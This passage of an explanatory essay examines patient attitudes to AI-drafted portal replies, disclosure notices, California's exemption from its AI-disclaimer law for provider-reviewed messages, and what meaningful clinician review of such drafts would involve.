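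Each person received three invented exchanges, one a week: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and one about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians had written some of the replies as they normally would, and GPT-3.5 had written the others, with minimal changes by physicians. Regardless of who had written a reply, the researchers either labelled it as written by a computer or a human, or left it unlabelled. They randomly assigned the 18 combinations of topic, writer and label.

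On a five-point scale, patients rated the AI's replies higher than physicians' replies by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Labelling a reply as computer-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 compared with no label. There was no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply. A truthfully labelled AI reply would therefore still have scored about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a truthfully labelled physician's reply. Among patients who saw the computer label, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% of those who saw no label.

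The model's replies were longer and more detailed, which is probably why patients liked them. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a smaller Stanford study, also found laypeople more satisfied with AI replies, and suggests that very short replies from clinicians may lower satisfaction. Laypeople in that study were most satisfied with the AI replies in cardiology, while clinicians rated those in endocrinology highest for information and empathy. Patients are better able to judge whether a reply is kind and clear than whether it is right, so the dizzy man might be very satisfied with a warm message that omits the question about fainting.

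The Duke experiment could not have detected such a problem, because physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy before the survey. It measured how patients react to accurate drafts with a good tone. The respondents were also older, more educated and more often White than the committee members who didn't answer, and none of them was waiting for a reply about their own health.

### Routine messages and medical ones

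In two studies published in JAMA Network Open in 2026, patients distinguished more clearly between routine and medical messages. One surveyed 1,185 patients and asked them to choose between a fast reply from AI and a slower one from a clinician. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports that 57.4% preferred the fast reply for matters such as appointments and refills, and 50.6% preferred it for general questions. For medical questions, 63.1% preferred to wait for a clinician.

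At Duke, by contrast, the computer label lowered satisfaction about as much for a refill as for a possible cancer. The two results are compatible because Duke's patients were reacting to a finished reply, while the 1,185 respondents in the later survey were choosing in advance. People may object in principle to AI for serious matters and still be content with a good answer when they read one. The later survey also asked people to choose between AI alone and a clinician alone, and most patients with a medical question get neither.

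One part of that survey, on mental health support, did cover reviewed drafts. In it, 50.2% of patients were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed and 44.3% with messages from AI alone, so review increased comfort by only 5.9 percentage points. More patients, 63.9%, wanted to hear directly from a therapist.

In the other study, researchers interviewed 40 patients at one academic medical centre. According to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, the patients saw portal messages as a way to get something done rather than build a relationship, and considered drafts useful help for busy clinicians. Nearly all insisted that a clinician review the draft before sending it. Some wanted clinicians to write the higher-stakes messages themselves or to talk in person.

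A hospital would find it hard to follow that line exactly, because someone must first recognise a message as high-stakes, and two of the flawed MedStar drafts treated emergencies as routine. A patient may also not know which kind of message he is sending, as with the dizzy man who asked a simple question about a tablet.

### Whether patients want to be told

Most of the 40 patients wanted to know when AI had drafted a message, but they had no clear preference about the wording or timing of the disclosure. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports that people in focus groups wanted AI-generated messages clearly distinguished from notes written by clinicians. Patients cannot reliably make that distinction themselves, although a Stanford clinician was sure that "patients can tell". Hu and colleagues report that five patient advisers in Yan's pilot could not identify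 the author of 76% of the messages they saw.

Cavalier and colleagues argue that hospitals should disclose the use of AI because patients have a right to know where their information comes from, and because disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly. Their case is mainly ethical, since they did not ask patients directly whether they wanted disclosure. When asked which of five notices they liked best, a third of the 893 patients who answered chose the shortest, which Duke is adopting: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools."

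That notice is pleasant to read but may mislead. Replies at Groningen that kept the draft's text typically kept most of its words, so it would be more accurate to describe such a message as written by software and edited by a doctor. Colorado's notice does this with the words "Automatically generated and then edited by" and the name of the clinician or staff member, though this would be inaccurate for a draft sent unedited. The patient can't tell from either notice whether the clinician checked his chart or thought about his question separately from the draft, which may be what he most wants to know.

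### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Since January 2025, these messages have had to include a statement that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a person.

California's AI disclaimer requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. Lawmakers added this exemption between May and August 2024, according to a Medical Board of California analysis (2024). The exemption does not specify when the review must happen, but Morgan Lewis interprets it as review before sending in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). On that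 reading, a California hospital that uses Epic's drafts in the usual way does not have to tell patients that AI generated them.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. It rewards hospitals for keeping a clinician involved, because without it a hospital whose clinicians checked every message would have the same duty as one that let software answer patients directly. A clinician who adopts a draft after checking it has also made it her own message, as she would with a template or a colleague's draft. Patients might also stop reading a notice that appeared on every message.

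But the exemption lets clinicians review a draft instead of disclosing it, while most of the patients interviewed wanted both. It also weakens enforcement. The state's medical boards can discipline physicians who break the law, and Morgan Lewis expected the boards to set up a complaints process. However, a patient whose reply has no notice has little reason to suspect that software drafted it, so he is unlikely to complain that nobody reviewed it properly.

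A May 2026 paper from the Medical Board of California explains that the state's Medical Practice Act, which sets general rules for physicians, requires no specific notice to patients about AI. The paper refers instead to the standard of care under the facts of each case, a test that is usually applied after something has gone wrong.

Published hospital policies on who is responsible for AI-drafted text are hard to find. TechTarget reports that most organisations require clinicians to review drafts before sending them, but neither Garcia and colleagues nor English and colleagues describe a policy on who is responsible for the model's errors. The 40-interview study recommends that hospitals set up a "responsibility pathway" for drafted content, and Hu and colleagues call for guidelines on accountability, which suggests that many hospitals don't yet have them. The notices in Colorado and San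 Diego name one clinician or staff member as the person who edited the text, and a patient would naturally hold that person responsible.

### What a review has to include

California's exemption protects patients only if the provider's review catches the problems a patient would want caught. The exemption requires both reading and reviewing, so reading alone is presumably not enough, but it does not describe what else the provider has to do.

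A clinician could open the draft for the dizzy man, read all 40 words, correct his name and send it without considering whether he can wait three weeks. Most people would agree that she had reviewed it, and a hospital could use its audit log to show that she opened and changed the draft. The MedStar physicians missed about two thirds of the serious errors, but all of their messages would qualify for the exemption under this loose meaning of "reviewed".

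To protect the patient, the clinician would have to open his chart, make the draft's three medical decisions again herself, and notice that the draft doesn't ask about fainting. Reviewing a reply about a gift basket or a refill would take a moment, but reviewing one about a new symptom could easily take longer than typing a short reply.

Stricter review might also remove some of the relief that clinicians reported at Stanford. If drafts only spare them the work of phrasing an answer, stricter review would take away little of that relief. If drafts also spare them some of the work of deciding what the answer should be, that saving contributes to both the relief and the risk, and stricter review would reduce it. The task load score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures how demanding the work felt, not which part became easier.

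The interview team recommends software that stops clinicians from sending messages they have not reviewed. Software can easily check that someone opened a draft or scrolled to the end, but this confirms review only in the loose sense. For messages about symptoms, a better check might be to ask the clinician, before she sees the draft, how soon the patient needs care. She would then have to decide whether the man's dizziness can wait before reading a reply that assumes it can. The hospital could compare her answer with the advice she sent. The extra step would take several seconds per message, and hospitals would need to test whether clinicians answered the question more carefully than they now review the drafts.
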